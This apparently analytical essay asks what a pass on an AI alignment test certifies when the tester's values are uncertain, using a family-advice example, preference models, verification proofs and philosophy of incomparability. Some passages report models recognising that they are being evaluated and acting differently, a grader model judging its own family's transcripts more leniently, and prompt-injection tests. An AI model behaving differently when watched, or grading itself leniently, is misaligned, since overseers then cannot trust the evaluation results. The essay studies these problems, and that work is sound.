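# What an Alignment Test Can Certify When the Tester's Own Values Are Uncertain

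## What an alignment test compares and what a pass claims

An AI system is aligned, in the ordinary sense, when it does what the people responsible for it want and avoids what they would condemn. An alignment test checks this by running the system on a finite set of cases and comparing its behaviour in each case with a human judgement of what is acceptable. The person who judges is the tester. A verdict is the tester's judgement on one piece of behaviour, and it may be a yes or no, a rating, or a choice between two replies. The system passes if its behaviour agrees with the verdicts often enough to meet a threshold set in advance. Developers run such tests before they release a model. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, has chapters on whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users and misbehaves in realistic work environments.

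All of this assumes that the tester has values, knows roughly what they are, and expresses them in the verdicts. But people are often unsure what they value, and the same person may answer differently when the question is reworded or repeated a month later. So what a pass shows depends on how the verdicts relate to the tester's values.

### A test of family advice

Suppose a company has built an assistant that answers questions about family conflicts. A woman writes that her younger brother has borrowed money from her three times and repaid none of it. She plans to skip his wedding and asks whether that is fair. Reply A points out that, by her own account, she has never asked for the money back, and that her absence would punish him for a complaint he has not heard. Reply B tells her that her anger makes sense and suggests she wait a few weeks before deciding. Reply A is more candid and reply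 B is kinder, so a tester who cares about both qualities has to decide how to weigh them.

The company collects 200 such messages. The assistant replies once to each, and the tester marks every reply acceptable or unacceptable. The company has set the passing threshold at 90%, or 180 acceptable replies. The tester approves 184, so the assistant passes.

The tester's values are whatever the tester cares about in advice, including how much unkindness they would accept for a given amount of candour. Nobody sees these values directly, and the tester may never have put them into words. The verdicts are the 200 marks on the form, and the behaviour is the 200 replies. The certificate is the claim the company bases on the pass, for instance that the assistant "gives sound advice on family conflicts". People can inspect only the marks and the replies, but the certificate is about the tester's values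 and how the assistant would reply to many messages that nobody has sent yet.

Real assessments have the same parts, often with a model as the tester. The main alignment evidence in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes an automated audit of about 4,100 sessions per model. An investigator model probes the model under study, and an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, judges the transcripts on several dozen dimensions. These include warmth and sycophancy (excessive praise or agreement that nobody asked for), so the advice example resembles real tests. Human experts also reviewed hundreds of transcripts. Anthropic considers the audit scores useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on the mix of scenarios. Earlier, in July 2026, Anthropic based a comparative certificate on the same kind of audit when it described Claude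 Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on that measure.

### Two gaps between the result and the certificate

The certificate goes beyond the test result in two ways. It extends the result from the 200 messages to all others, and from the tester's verdicts to the tester's values.

Most public argument about alignment tests concerns whether results from tested cases carry over to untested ones. The concern is reasonable because a system may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Anthropic gives an example close to the advice case, in which an early version of Claude Mythos 5.1 talked over many simulated months with a user who had become heavily dependent on it. The model declined to make the user's major decisions and kept pointing the user towards other people and a therapist. Nothing in the prompts or replies mentioned a grader, but a tool that translates a model's internal activity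 into text suggested that the model was treating the conversation as a graded exercise. The concern grew with the next release. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge model flagged 43% of the audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2 as cases where an internal awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5 was 32%. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how far, or in which direction, this awareness changes the models' behaviour.

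Even if that problem were solved, so that the assistant behaved identically whether or not anyone was watching and the company could test it on a million messages, it would be no easier to infer values from verdicts, because more messages only produce more verdicts of the same kind. This gap between verdicts and values is the less familiar of the two and the one that matters here.

The pass rate can also hide where the gap is widest. In most family quarrels, candour and kindness call for much the same reply, and a tester will have little trouble judging it. If this holds for 180 of the 200 messages and the two values conflict in the other 20, an assistant that handles every easy message perfectly and every hard one badly still scores 90% and passes. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that current evaluation has this defect in general, because averages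 hide the cases in which values conflict, legitimate stakeholders disagree or the request lacks necessary context. It adds that the makers of alignment datasets filter out examples on which annotators disagree, which removes the cases that would expose a conflict. To illustrate this, the researchers wrote 91 prompts of these kinds and put them to four models. Only 13.7% of the 364 responses handled the difficulty properly, and 27.2% did so at least in part. Some of the failures looked cautious or factually precise at first reading. The prompts are synthetic and were chosen for their difficulty, so the percentages don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. They do support the narrower point that a model can have a respectable average and still handle the hard cases poorly, and those are also the cases in which testers are least likely to be sure of their own values.

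### The argument for a ceiling

Put as an argument, the worry about verdicts and values has four steps.

1. A pass records agreement between behaviour and verdicts on the cases tried.
2. Verdicts report the tester's values imperfectly.
3. The imperfection cannot be wholly corrected from the verdicts themselves.
4. So a pass certifies agreement with the tester's values only up to the imperfection that remains.

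The first step is almost true by definition, but it holds only if the verdicts are the only standard that feeds into the result. Some safety tests don't rely on a tester's verdicts. When Anthropic measured whether hidden instructions on a web page could hijack its models, a program inside each of 110 test environments checked whether the attack had succeeded, so no tester had to judge the transcript. Somebody had still decided beforehand which outcomes count as a successful attack. A program can't check family advice this way, because no event settles whether reply A was too harsh.

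The step also assumes that somebody set a threshold before seeing the result, but testers are often less strict in practice. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) complains that in the biological-risk tests for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then goes by feel. He asks what number would have crossed the threshold, though he agrees with most of the resulting decisions. If the company chooses the threshold after the scores are in, its judgement affects both the verdicts and what counts as enough of them.

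The second step is true only if the tester has values distinct from the verdicts, and the verdicts sometimes depart from those values. This could happen when the tester misreads a message, tires after the hundredth reply, or favours an answer because it is well written. One could deny the step in two ways. First, valuing candour might consist only in giving verdicts in its favour, in which case a verdict cannot misreport a value. Second, the tester may have no determinate preference between candour and kindness in the case of the brother's wedding, so a verdict on that case would have no value to misreport. The second objection does little to save the certificate, because the certificate is supposed to show agreement with the tester's values, and in such cases those values do not exist.

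The argument depends mostly on the third step, which requires that at least two different combinations of values and errors produce the same verdicts. Suppose one tester, Ruth, values candour above kindness, but blunt replies make her wince and she marks them down without noticing. Another, Karim, values kindness above candour and judges without error. Their forms are identical on all 200 replies. Ruth approved many replies that conflict with her values and Karim approved none that conflict with his, but nothing on either form shows who filled it in. Whether real testers resemble Ruth often enough to matter is an empirical question. If their errors were random, with no lean towards kindness or candour, repeating the questions and averaging the answers would remove most of the error, and the third step would have little force.

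The words "from the verdicts themselves" limit the third step. A psychologist who knew how strongly people wince at blunt replies could correct Ruth's form, but that knowledge would come from outside the form. The step also wouldn't apply to a tester who could write their values down as a function that scores every reply, because the company could then check the assistant against the function instead of the verdicts.

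The conclusion follows only if the pass is the company's only evidence. If the company also knows how the family conflicts turned out, or what the people who wrote in thought a year later, the certificate may have other support. The conclusion also doesn't establish how large the remaining imperfection is, and a small one may be harmless. In the example, the assistant cleared the threshold by four replies. If the tester's values would not support five of the approvals, and no replies were wrongly rejected, the pass would become a fail. If the tester had approved all 200 replies, the assistant would still pass without those five.

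The ceiling limits what the company may claim about the assistant. The assistant may be better than anyone can certify, and its advice may fit the tester's values perfectly. The company could instead make a more modest claim, such as "this tester approved 184 of these 200 replies." Few people would buy the assistant because of that claim, but it is true whatever the tester's values are, so the ceiling does not apply to it.

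### Reliability and validity

Psychologists who design questionnaires distinguish between reliability and validity. A measurement is reliable if it gives the same answer under the same conditions, and valid if it measures what the measurer wanted to measure. The distinction also applies to verdicts.

A tester who rejects every reply longer than 150 words is perfectly reliable, because they would mark the same 200 replies the same way next month, but their verdicts are nearly worthless as judgements of advice. Ruth is a subtler case, since her wince is as consistent as a word count. High reliability therefore doesn't establish validity, but low reliability does limit it. A tester who decides by coin toss cannot be tracking candour, kindness or anything else, and one who does so in a tenth of cases isn't tracking their own values in that tenth.

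Reliability is also easier to check than validity. The company can check it just by asking again and comparing the answers, but to check validity it needs some independent way to know the tester's values, which it lacks.

A comparison can expose one failure of validity without ruling out others. Anthropic asked its models to grade the same transcripts of unacceptable behaviour twice, telling the grader either that Claude had written them or that a different company's model had. Valid grades would not have changed with the label. Claude Mythos 5.1 graded more leniently when told that the author was Claude, by about 0.1 points on a ten-point scale. The effect is tiny, but repeating the grading under the same label would never have revealed it. The comparison doesn't show whether the grades were otherwise right.

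### The Bradley-Terry model

When a tester chooses between two replies, a simple formula connects the choices to the values that supposedly lie behind them. It bears the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. According to Bao and colleagues, most developers who train a model on human preferences use it to turn pairwise choices into a numerical reward. Write uA for the value the tester places on reply A and uB for the value of reply B. The chance that the tester chooses A is then

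P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB)))

If the two values are equal, the exponential is 1 and the chance is one half. If A is better by 1.39, exp(−1.39) is about 0.25, and 1 divided by 1.25 is 0.80, so the tester picks the candid reply in 80% of trials and the kind one in 20%. An analyst who sees only the choices can also work backwards to the gap in value, provided the model is true of the tester. Choices of 80% to 20% are odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39.

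A tester's choice between two replies depends only on the difference between the values they assign to them, so adding ten to both values changes no choice. A record of choices can therefore show that the tester ranks reply A above reply B without showing whether either reply is acceptable, which a certificate of sound advice needs to establish.

The model also assumes that each reply has one fixed value for the tester, and that any wavering is random error around it. But the same 80% can arise without any wavering. If five testers judge the wedding case, and four always choose A while the fifth always chooses B, an analyst who pools their choices still gets a gap of 1.39. The model also gives each reply a single number, so candour and kindness have to be combined into one sum. Bao and colleagues object that a high score on one value can then hide a serious failing on another. If reply A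 gets 9 points for candour and 3 for kindness, reply B gets 6 for each, and the two values are weighted equally, both replies total 12. The gap is zero, and the model predicts that each reply will be chosen 50% of the time. It makes the same prediction for a tester who finds the replies equally good and for one who is torn between them and cannot say whether candour or kindness matters more.

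## Testing a system against values that can be written down

A tester who could write down how much candour counts against kindness could use those weights to settle the wedding case. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) examines what a test can establish for such a tester. The aim was a short set of questions, like a driving test, that a person could put to any robot to find out whether it shares their values. Under strong assumptions such a test exists, and passing it amounts to proof that the robot shares the person's values.

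The assumptions concern how much access the tester and the robot have to their own values. A tester has explicit values if they can write down a function that scores every situation, and implicit values if they can only act or choose between given options. Likewise, the robot's values are explicit if it can report its scoring function and implicit if it can only reveal its choices. The proofs need a tester with explicit values.

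### How much value a system may lose

The written function is a reward function, which gives a number of points to every state the robot can be in. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value from a given state is the total number of points it can expect to collect from there, with later points counting for less. Write V*(s) for the most that any policy could collect from state s, and V(s) for what the robot's policy collects, both by the tester's reward function. The robot is ε-aligned if

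V*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε for every state s

If ε is 5, the robot may fall up to 5 points short of the best possible score from any starting point, and if ε is 0, it must get the best possible score from every one. This is a much stricter standard than a pass rate. The assistant that passes on easy messages alone isn't ε-aligned if even one of its bad replies falls short by more than ε.

A test can still give the wrong result, so Brown and colleagues set separate limits on the chance of a false pass, in which a robot that is not ε-aligned passes, and the chance of a false fail. They look for the shortest test that meets both limits. Verification is exact when ε and the chance of a false pass are both zero.

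### From comparisons to safe weights

Exact verification requires the robot to score situations by a weighted sum of the same features the tester uses. The robot must also be rational, meaning that it always takes an action that is best by its own weights.

The advice example shows why these assumptions help. Reply A had 9 points for candour and 3 for kindness, and reply B had 6 for each. Say the tester writes down a weight of 2 for candour and 1 for kindness, which makes reply A worth 21 and reply B worth 18. An assistant with unknown weights c for candour and k for kindness agrees that A is better only if

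9c + 3k > 6c + 6k

which simplifies to c > k. On a plane where each point is a possible pair of weights, the line c = k divides the plane in two, and the assistant's weights must lie on one side of it. That side is a half-space.

A third reply, C, is brutally frank and scores 10 for candour and 0 for kindness. The tester's weights make it worth 20, just below reply A. An assistant with weights c for candour and k for kindness also prefers A to C if 9c + 3k > 10c, or c < 3k. So an assistant that agrees with the tester on both comparisons must weight candour more than kindness but less than three times as much. Any rational assistant whose weights fall in that range will send reply A when these are the three options. Weights of 5 for candour and 2 for kindness pass, but weights of 4 and 1 fail because they make reply C worth 40 and reply A only 39.

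The calculation is similar for a robot that makes a long series of moves. For each state, the tester picks an action that is best by their reward function and one that is worse. They calculate how much of each feature the robot would accumulate after each action if it then followed the tester's best policy. The difference between the two totals gives one inequality in the weights. Brown and colleagues call the set of weights that satisfy all these inequalities the aligned reward polytope, and they prove that a rational robot whose weights lie in it behaves optimally by the tester's reward function.

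The inequalities must rule out ties, because a robot whose weights are all zero would satisfy every inequality that allowed one. Such a robot is indifferent to everything, so any behaviour is rational for it, including the worst.

The proof also shows only that robots inside the polytope are aligned, and a robot outside it may be aligned too. For example, two routes might be equally good and a third worse. A robot that ranks one good route first, the bad route second and the other good route last will always take a good route, yet it violates an inequality. The test can therefore fail an aligned robot but cannot pass a misaligned one, which is the better kind of error for a certificate.

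How the tester checks the robot's weights depends on what the robot can report. If it can state its weights, one query is enough. If it can only state its reward for individual states, the tester needs no more reports than there are features, and then solves a set of linear equations. A robot that can only choose between two courses of action never reveals its weights, but each choice confirms or refutes an inequality about them. In every case the proof depends on the answers coming from the same weights that drive the robot's behaviour, which is a large assumption for a system that may recognise a test.

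### Two questions on an island

Brown and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot on a small grid. The robot walks over white cells to a green goal and should stay out of the blue water. The tester's reward function gives 50 points for green, −1 for white and −50 for blue. Two preference questions are enough to verify any rational robot that shares these features. One checks that the robot would rather reach the goal than visit more white cells, and the other that it would rather cross white cells than blue ones.

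Consider two simplified questions, without discounting, for a robot whose weights are g for green, w for white and b for blue. In the first, one route steps onto the green goal and the other crosses eight white cells without reaching it. The tester scores them 50 and −8, and the robot agrees with the tester's ranking only if g > 8w. In the second, a detour crosses five white cells and a short cut crosses one white and one blue. The tester scores these −5 and −51, and the robot agrees only if 5w > w + b, which simplifies to 4w > b. A robot with weights of 10, −1 and −3 ranks the colours in the same order as the tester but fails the second question, because it scores the short cut −4 and the detour −5.

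Further questions are often redundant. For example, a tester doesn't need to ask whether the robot prefers the goal to two blue cells (g > 2b), because the robot has already shown that g > 8w, and 4w > b implies 8w > 2b. Brown and colleagues use linear programming to find and remove such questions, which can reduce a test over a whole grid of states and actions to two questions.

### From one environment to many

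Passing the island test certifies a system's behaviour only on the island. The advice assistant with weights of 5 and 2 agreed with the tester about replies A, B and C, but the two can disagree about replies to another message. Suppose one reply has 8 points for candour and none for kindness, and another has 4 for candour and 9 for kindness. The tester scores them 16 and 17 and picks the kinder one, while the assistant scores them 40 and 38 and picks the blunter one.

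More questions about the first message may not help. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that even unlimited ideal feedback in one environment can leave the weights too uncertain to rely on in another. For example, if all the replies are equally kind, comparing them will never reveal the weight on kindness. They address this by choosing several environments that expose different trade-offs.

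Brown and colleagues also prove that a tester who can build environments at will can use two queries to establish ε-alignment across all environments that have the same states and reward function, whatever the available actions and their effects. This theorem doesn't require the reward to be a weighted sum of features.

The tester first rescales their reward so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. In each test environment, the robot has two choices in every state except those two. It can stay there for good, or it can take a gamble that leads permanently to either the best state or the worst. Suppose the tester values a state at 0.6. In one environment the gamble succeeds 55% of the time, so the robot should stay, and in the other it succeeds 65% of the time, so the robot should gamble. A robot that does both must value the state between 0.55 and 0.65. If the tester sets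 the odds this way for every state and the robot always chooses correctly, its rewards are within 0.05 of the tester's. With a discount factor of 0.9, that error adds up to at most 0.5 over the whole future. The robot can overvalue its own plan by that much and undervalue the best plan by the same amount, so it loses at most 1 point out of a possible 10.

The test takes much more work than "two queries" suggests. Each query returns the robot's entire policy, so with 1,000 states the tester reads about 2,000 choices. The tester must also control what every action leads to and know their own reward for each state precisely enough to set the odds. The proof also has a small gap. It divides by the difference between the robot's best and worst rewards, so it doesn't cover a robot that values all states equally and happens to give the right answers.

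The best earlier method Brown and colleagues cite for learning another agent's reward function needs more queries as the number of states grows. Checking takes fewer queries because the tester already knows the answer they are looking for. A tester who doesn't know where a blunt reply falls between the worst and best outcomes cannot set up the first gamble.

### What watching a system cannot prove

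If the tester cannot assume that the robot is rational and can only watch what it does, exact verification is impossible even in a world with few states. Brown and colleagues prove this with a robot that acts at random. If one of its four possible moves in a state is best, the robot will make that move ten times in a row with probability (1/4)^10, or about one in a million. More observations shrink this chance but never bring it to zero. A robot that errs in only one of every 1,000 decisions on average is much harder to detect. If its errors are independent, it has an 82% chance of getting through 200 observations without a mistake.

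A tester who could read the robot's probabilities could avoid this problem by checking that every action with a non-zero probability is a best action. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a related limit for language models. If a model can respond to signs of a test, it may behave well in a finite test and differently outside it.

One could instead try to prove that a property holds for all inputs by analysing the system's internal computation. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) collects results showing that this is hard even when the specification is formal. Verifying simple properties of a common kind of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case. For one theoretical model of the transformer, the design behind most language models, the memory required for verification can grow exponentially. The half-space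 test avoids these difficulties because it assumes a rational robot with a simple reward function.

A tester who accepts a small chance of error can certify more kinds of system. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) replace the single reward function with a large population of written requirements. Each requirement has its own cases, its own measure of failure from 0 to 1, and a maximum acceptable average failure. The tester draws requirements at random, tries the system on fresh cases for each, and passes the system only if it meets every requirement drawn. By their formula, if the tester draws 120 requirements and tries 35 cases for each (4,200 in total), a system that exceeds the maximum by more than 0.1 on more than 5% of all the requirements has at most a 5% chance of passing.

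This certificate doesn't assume rationality or shared features, but it holds only for the population of requirements that the tester sampled from. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to choose requirements that faithfully express what people want. Their tester still needs explicit values but can write them down in pieces.

### Building the test from choices

Writing a reward function is hard even for experts on a familiar task. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications on self-driving cars and found that 13 rewarded particular driving habits as well as outcomes. One reward function penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) found that experts tended to weigh each action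 in each state separately, although the learning algorithm maximises the total reward. If a tester writes down the wrong function, the half-space proof still works, but it certifies agreement with that function and not with the tester's values.

Brown and colleagues therefore also tried to build a test for a tester with implicit values. In each question, the tester sees two simulated drives and chooses the better one. An algorithm uses the answers to estimate the weights and picks questions that should narrow the estimate quickly. The researchers then remove duplicate questions, questions on which the two drives differ by less than ε in estimated value, and redundant questions. The remaining questions form the test, and a system passes if it gives the tester's answer to every one.

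The first experiment used a simulated tester that answered questions according to a hidden reward function. The best tests classified other reward functions as aligned or misaligned with 100% accuracy. One of these tests needed only six of the 100 questions the simulated tester had answered, and accuracy improved little beyond 50 answers. The simulation suited the method because the hidden reward was a weighted sum of the right features. The standard of correctness was also close to the test, since a reward function counted as aligned if it agreed with the hidden one on the suitable questions from a longer run of the same procedure.

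With real human preferences, accuracy peaked at 72%. Guessing would score around 50%, because the researchers had tried to make about half of the reward functions in the trial aligned. The pilot can't show whether human inconsistency caused the fall from 100% to 72%. The preferences came from the researchers themselves, at most four people, and the paper doesn't report how often they would have given the same answer twice. Their values may also have depended on things the features left out.

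The standard of correctness also changed. For each reward function, the researchers looked at one drive that was optimal under it and labelled the function aligned if the drive looked reasonable. They call this "unjustified", because a function that produces a good drive from one starting point can still produce bad ones from states that drive never reaches. Some of the 28% may therefore be labelling errors. If the test and the labels were each right 83% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, they would agree in about 72% of cases.

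The pattern of errors is slightly more informative. Raising ε removed the questions with the smallest differences in value. As the researchers raised it, accuracy rose at first, mainly because fewer aligned functions failed. Unreliable human answers to close questions would produce this pattern, but so would perfectly reliable answers, because an aligned function with slightly different weights can rank two nearly equal drives the other way. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask the same people the same questions again.

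The method works poorly when the tester's answers contradict each other. If the tester prefers reply A to reply B on Monday and B to A on Friday, and both answers stay in the test, no system can pass, because it would need both c > k and k > c. Other methods can infer values from choices that are sometimes mistaken, but they require a model of how the mistakes arise.

Later work has mostly avoided the difficulty. Larian and colleagues assume an expert teacher who knows the true weights. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) does start from a person's choices, and its method guarantees that the answers never conflict by choosing each question so that either answer is compatible with all the previous ones. As a result, no question is repeated. Suppose the tester who weights candour at 2 and kindness at 1 mistakenly picks reply B on the first question. The method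 discards every pair of weights that puts candour above kindness, including the true pair. The tester's later answers are correct and push the estimate as far towards candour as the remaining region allows. The method ends with nearly equal weights, and the answers contain no sign of the mistake.

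## Why a tester may be unable to state their values

A tester who cannot say how much weight to give candour relative to kindness cannot write the reward function that an exact test needs. This can happen because the tester has an answer but fails to find it, or because there is no answer.

### Four conditions that look alike from outside

The ratio r is the weight of one point of candour divided by the weight of one point of kindness. In the brother's wedding case, reply A (9 points for candour, 3 for kindness) is better than reply B (6 for each) exactly when r is above 1.

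A tester lacks insight if r has a definite value that they would stand by on reflection, but they report a different value or none. For example, a tester writes on a questionnaire that kindness comes first. Over 200 messages, she approves the candid reply whenever candor and kindness conflict, and when she rereads her marks a week later, she would change none of them. Her r is above 1, so her questionnaire answer is wrong. Ruth, who winces at blunt replies, may by contrast describe her values correctly, but she doesn't know what is driving her marks.

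Under moral uncertainty, the tester believes that one value of r is correct but doesn't know which. Suppose a tester gives a 60% probability to a view that weights candour at 2 and kindness at 1, so that reply A wins by 3 points, and 40% to a view with the weights reversed, so that reply B wins by 3. The better bet depends on how points on the two views compare. If they matter equally, reply A is ahead by 1.8 to 1.2, but if a point on the second view matters twice as much, reply B is ahead by 2.4 to 1.8. Neither view includes a way to compare its points with the other's. In the philosophical study *Hard Choices*, Levi (1986) compares moral knowledge with scientific knowledge, since both are incomplete and inquiry can improve both. A certificate of agreement with this tester's values is then ambiguous between what the tester believes now and what they would believe after more inquiry.

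A tester has an unresolved conflict if their commitments rule out some values of r but leave several open, and nothing else they care about narrows the choice to one. They might insist, for example, that a point of candour is worth at least half a point of kindness but less than three points. The answer in the wedding case depends on whether r is above or below 1, which this tester has never decided. They need not think that a correct value exists.

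Incomparability concerns the replies themselves. Two replies are incomparable as advice if neither is better and they are not equally good, even for someone who knows every relevant fact and has thought the matter through. Some philosophers think such a pair can still be related in a fourth way, called being on a par. For example, a tester with no deadline and no doubts about what candour and kindness are might study both replies and conclude that neither is better advice and that they aren't equally good.

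All four testers may hesitate, say "I can't tell" and answer differently next month, but different things would help them. A record of past judgements could correct the questionnaire, and a good moral argument could move the uncertain tester. The conflicted tester needs to make a decision. If the replies are incomparable, nothing the tester learns will rank them. In these last two cases, the tester's values are unsettled but they still have to mark the form, and they may form a preference from whatever the question draws attention to.

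Not knowing the facts can cause the same hesitation. Levi describes a physician who believes that abortion is wrong unless it prevents the mother's death or serious physical harm to her, and who doesn't know whether this mother will survive the pregnancy. The physician's values are settled, but the physician still can't tell from them what to do. Likewise, a tester may know their r exactly and still not know whether the brother remembers the loans. More detail in the message would fix this, so the company should rule out missing facts before attributing the hesitation to the tester's values.

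### The small-improvement argument

The leading argument that some options have no ranking starts with two options that are hard to compare and slightly improves one of them. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, traces the argument to the philosopher Ronald de Sousa. In the wedding case, A+ is reply A with one clumsy phrase fixed.

1. Reply A is neither better nor worse advice than reply B.
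2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A is not better than B, not worse than B, and not equally good.

The third premise excludes equality. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B, including A+. Chang's example compares a career in corporate law with one in philosophy. An extra $1,000 in salary improves the legal career, but it doesn't seem to make that career better than the philosophical one. The conclusion implies incomparability only if "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways two things can compare. Chang calls this assumption the Trichotomy Thesis and rejects it.

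A reward function that gives every reply one number cannot reproduce this pattern, because either two numbers are equal or one is larger. The pattern could in principle show up in a record of choices. Suppose a tester picks A+ over A in 99% of trials, which implies a gap in value of about 4.6 under the Bradley-Terry model. If they split evenly between A and B, the model gives both the same value and predicts that A+ will beat B 99% of the time. A tester who splits evenly between A+ and B as well doesn't fit the model.

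Even so, such a record wouldn't prove that the replies are incomparable. Very different replies are harder to compare than nearly identical ones, so a tester who has a complete ranking but makes larger errors on harder comparisons would leave almost the same record.

### Ignorance, parity or vagueness

One objection is that the tester may not know which reply is better. The first and third premises would then describe only the tester's ignorance, not how the replies compare. Chang first answers this with an example about taste. Someone tries a pungent coffee and a fragrant tea and judges that neither tastes better to them. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better to them than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. There is no hidden fact about how the drinks taste to this person, so it is hard to see what they could be ignorant of.

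Advice isn't a matter of taste in this way, so Chang adds a case where no one has that authority. An appointments committee studies the published work of two philosophers at length, takes outside opinions, argues, and concludes that neither has shown more talent. The members have positive evidence for this conclusion, not just a lack of evidence for either candidate. Anyone who insists that one candidate must be ahead, or that they are exactly level, has to explain why careful people so often get this wrong.

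Chang's last answer doesn't depend on a particular pair. If X and Y are two very different careers, a large enough raise makes X better than Y, and a large enough pay cut makes it worse. Chang finds it plausible that a single dollar can never turn a worse career into a better one. If so, some version of X is neither better nor worse than Y. That version can't be equal to Y, because then removing fifty cents would make it worse than Y and adding fifty cents would make it better, so a difference of one dollar would turn a worse career into a better one.

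One reply is that a dollar sometimes does make the difference. According to epistemicism, a theory of vague language, words such as "bald" have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. Flanigan and Halstead (2018) argue in *The Small Improvement Argument, Epistemicism and Incomparability* that if this theory is true, the options in small-improvement cases are comparable. The wedding case would then have a correct verdict that no tester could know. A test might miss it on every hard message, however carefully the testers were chosen.

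Chang thinks that many such options are comparable, but by a relation other than better, worse or equal. She supposes that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative and that they are not equally creative. She then imagines a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a hopeless one she names Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the previous one in a single respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. If one small change can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, then Mozart is comparable with every sculptor on the line, including Michelangelo. Since none of the three relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, a fourth must, and she calls it parity.

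The argument works only where gains in one respect can offset losses in another. A tester who refuses any trade-off between candour and kindness might call one reply better only if it is at least as good on both and better on one. By this rule, a reply that scores 8.9 for candour and 6 for kindness is incomparable with reply A, but raising its candour score to 9 makes it better than A, so a tenth of a point is enough to make the two comparable. Chang accepts such exceptions and allows that they may involve real incomparability.

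John Broome thinks that hard comparisons are borderline cases of a vague word, as some colours are borderline cases of "redder than this orange". In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, he treats a vague word as a package of precise meanings, or sharpenings. A statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. In the advice case, each sharpening of "better advice" could fix one value of r. If some sharpenings put r above 1 and others below, then "reply A is better" is neither definitely true nor definitely false.

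Broome's main argument concerns a pair of choices, adapted from Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student in wartime France who must either stay with his mother or try to join the Free French in Britain. On the first day the student turns down a fairly safe passage and stays. On the second day he accepts a more dangerous one. He ends up with a worse passage than the one he turned down, so it seems that he must have gone wrong somewhere.

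The same thing can happen on a tester's form. On Monday the tester prefers reply A to reply B, which requires r above 1. On Tuesday they prefer a slightly less candid version of B, with 5.9 points for candour and 6 for kindness, to reply A. That requires r below about 0.97. No value of r is consistent with both preferences. On Broome's account, at least one of them is definitely wrong, although there may be no fact about which. If A is instead definitely neither better than, worse than nor equal to the other two replies, Broome finds no convincing explanation of why a person with these preferences must have made a mistake. He counts this against any such relation, including parity.

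Part of Broome's earlier case relied on a "collapsing principle": if X is definitely not redder than Y, but it is not definite that Y is not redder than X, then Y is definitely redder. He now accepts a counterexample from the philosopher Luke Elson, who likes to holiday in large countries but doesn't otherwise care about their size. Ireland is definitely not large and France is borderline, so Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France. France is better on the sharpenings of "large" that include it but not on the others, so it isn't definitely better, as the principle would require. Broome still thinks the principle may hold in ordinary cases.

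Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, replies that vagueness and hard choices respond differently to an arbitrary decision. If a man is borderline bald, people can stipulate that he counts as bald, and nothing is left to settle. If someone choosing between banking and interior design stipulates that banking is better, how the careers compare is still an open question. The company's form seems to resemble the career choice. The company could print the rule "when torn, prefer candour" on it, and testers would apply the rule consistently, but few would think this settled which reply the woman ought to receive.

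The dispute affects how many errors an auditor should count. Suppose the form contains 20 pairs of verdicts like Monday's and Tuesday's. On Broome's reading, and on the epistemicist one, at least 20 of the 40 verdicts are wrong. If the replies are on a par, it may be that none of the verdicts are wrong. The marks on the form are the same on every reading, and nobody has settled which reading is correct.

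### Levi's admissible rankings

Levi's treatment of conflict avoids much of this dispute because it describes the tester's commitments and makes no claim about how the replies really compare. Most accounts of rational choice assume that a person with several values has already combined them into one ranking. Levi denies this and represents the person by all the rankings their commitments leave open. These are the admissible rankings, though Levi calls them "permissible" and reserves "admissible" for options that come out best on at least one of them. A rational person should choose an option that is admissible in Levi's sense, but it need not be the best one, since there may be no single best.

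Two options can be unranked without being tied. In Levi's example, Jones owes Smith money and can repay in cash, repay by cheque or not repay. His commitment to paying debts puts cash and cheque above not paying, but it doesn't imply any ranking between cash and cheque, not even that they are equal.

The conflicted tester from earlier allows any value of r from 0.5 up to, but not including, 3. Both A and B are admissible, since A is better when r is above 1 and B is better when it is below. The brutally frank reply C, with 10 points for candour and none for kindness, is worse than A throughout this range, so it is inadmissible. If B and C were the only options, C would be admissible, because it is better than B whenever r is above 1.5. So this tester could reasonably accept C when the only alternative is B, but refuse it when A is also available.

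This tester can still make mistakes. A reply with 5 points for each quality is worse than B whatever r is, so preferring it to B conflicts with every ranking the tester's commitments allow. Because an unsettled value leaves only some verdicts open, a certificate could in principle be limited to claims that hold on all of those rankings.

The set also reproduces the small-improvement pattern. If A's candour rises from 9 to 9.1, the new reply beats A on every admissible ranking. But it beats B only when r is above about 0.97, so B is still ahead for part of the range. If "better" means better on every admissible ranking, all three premises are true of a tester who is merely undecided. The small-improvement argument therefore doesn't distinguish an undecided tester from a pair of replies that nobody could rank. Chang notes this difference in a footnote, saying that on Levi's view the ordinary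 relations aren't ruled out and each is admissible.

Taking the middle of the range, r = 1.75, would give the company a usable reward function that ranks reply A first, but the tester never chose that figure. Another tester with the same commitments could choose 0.8.

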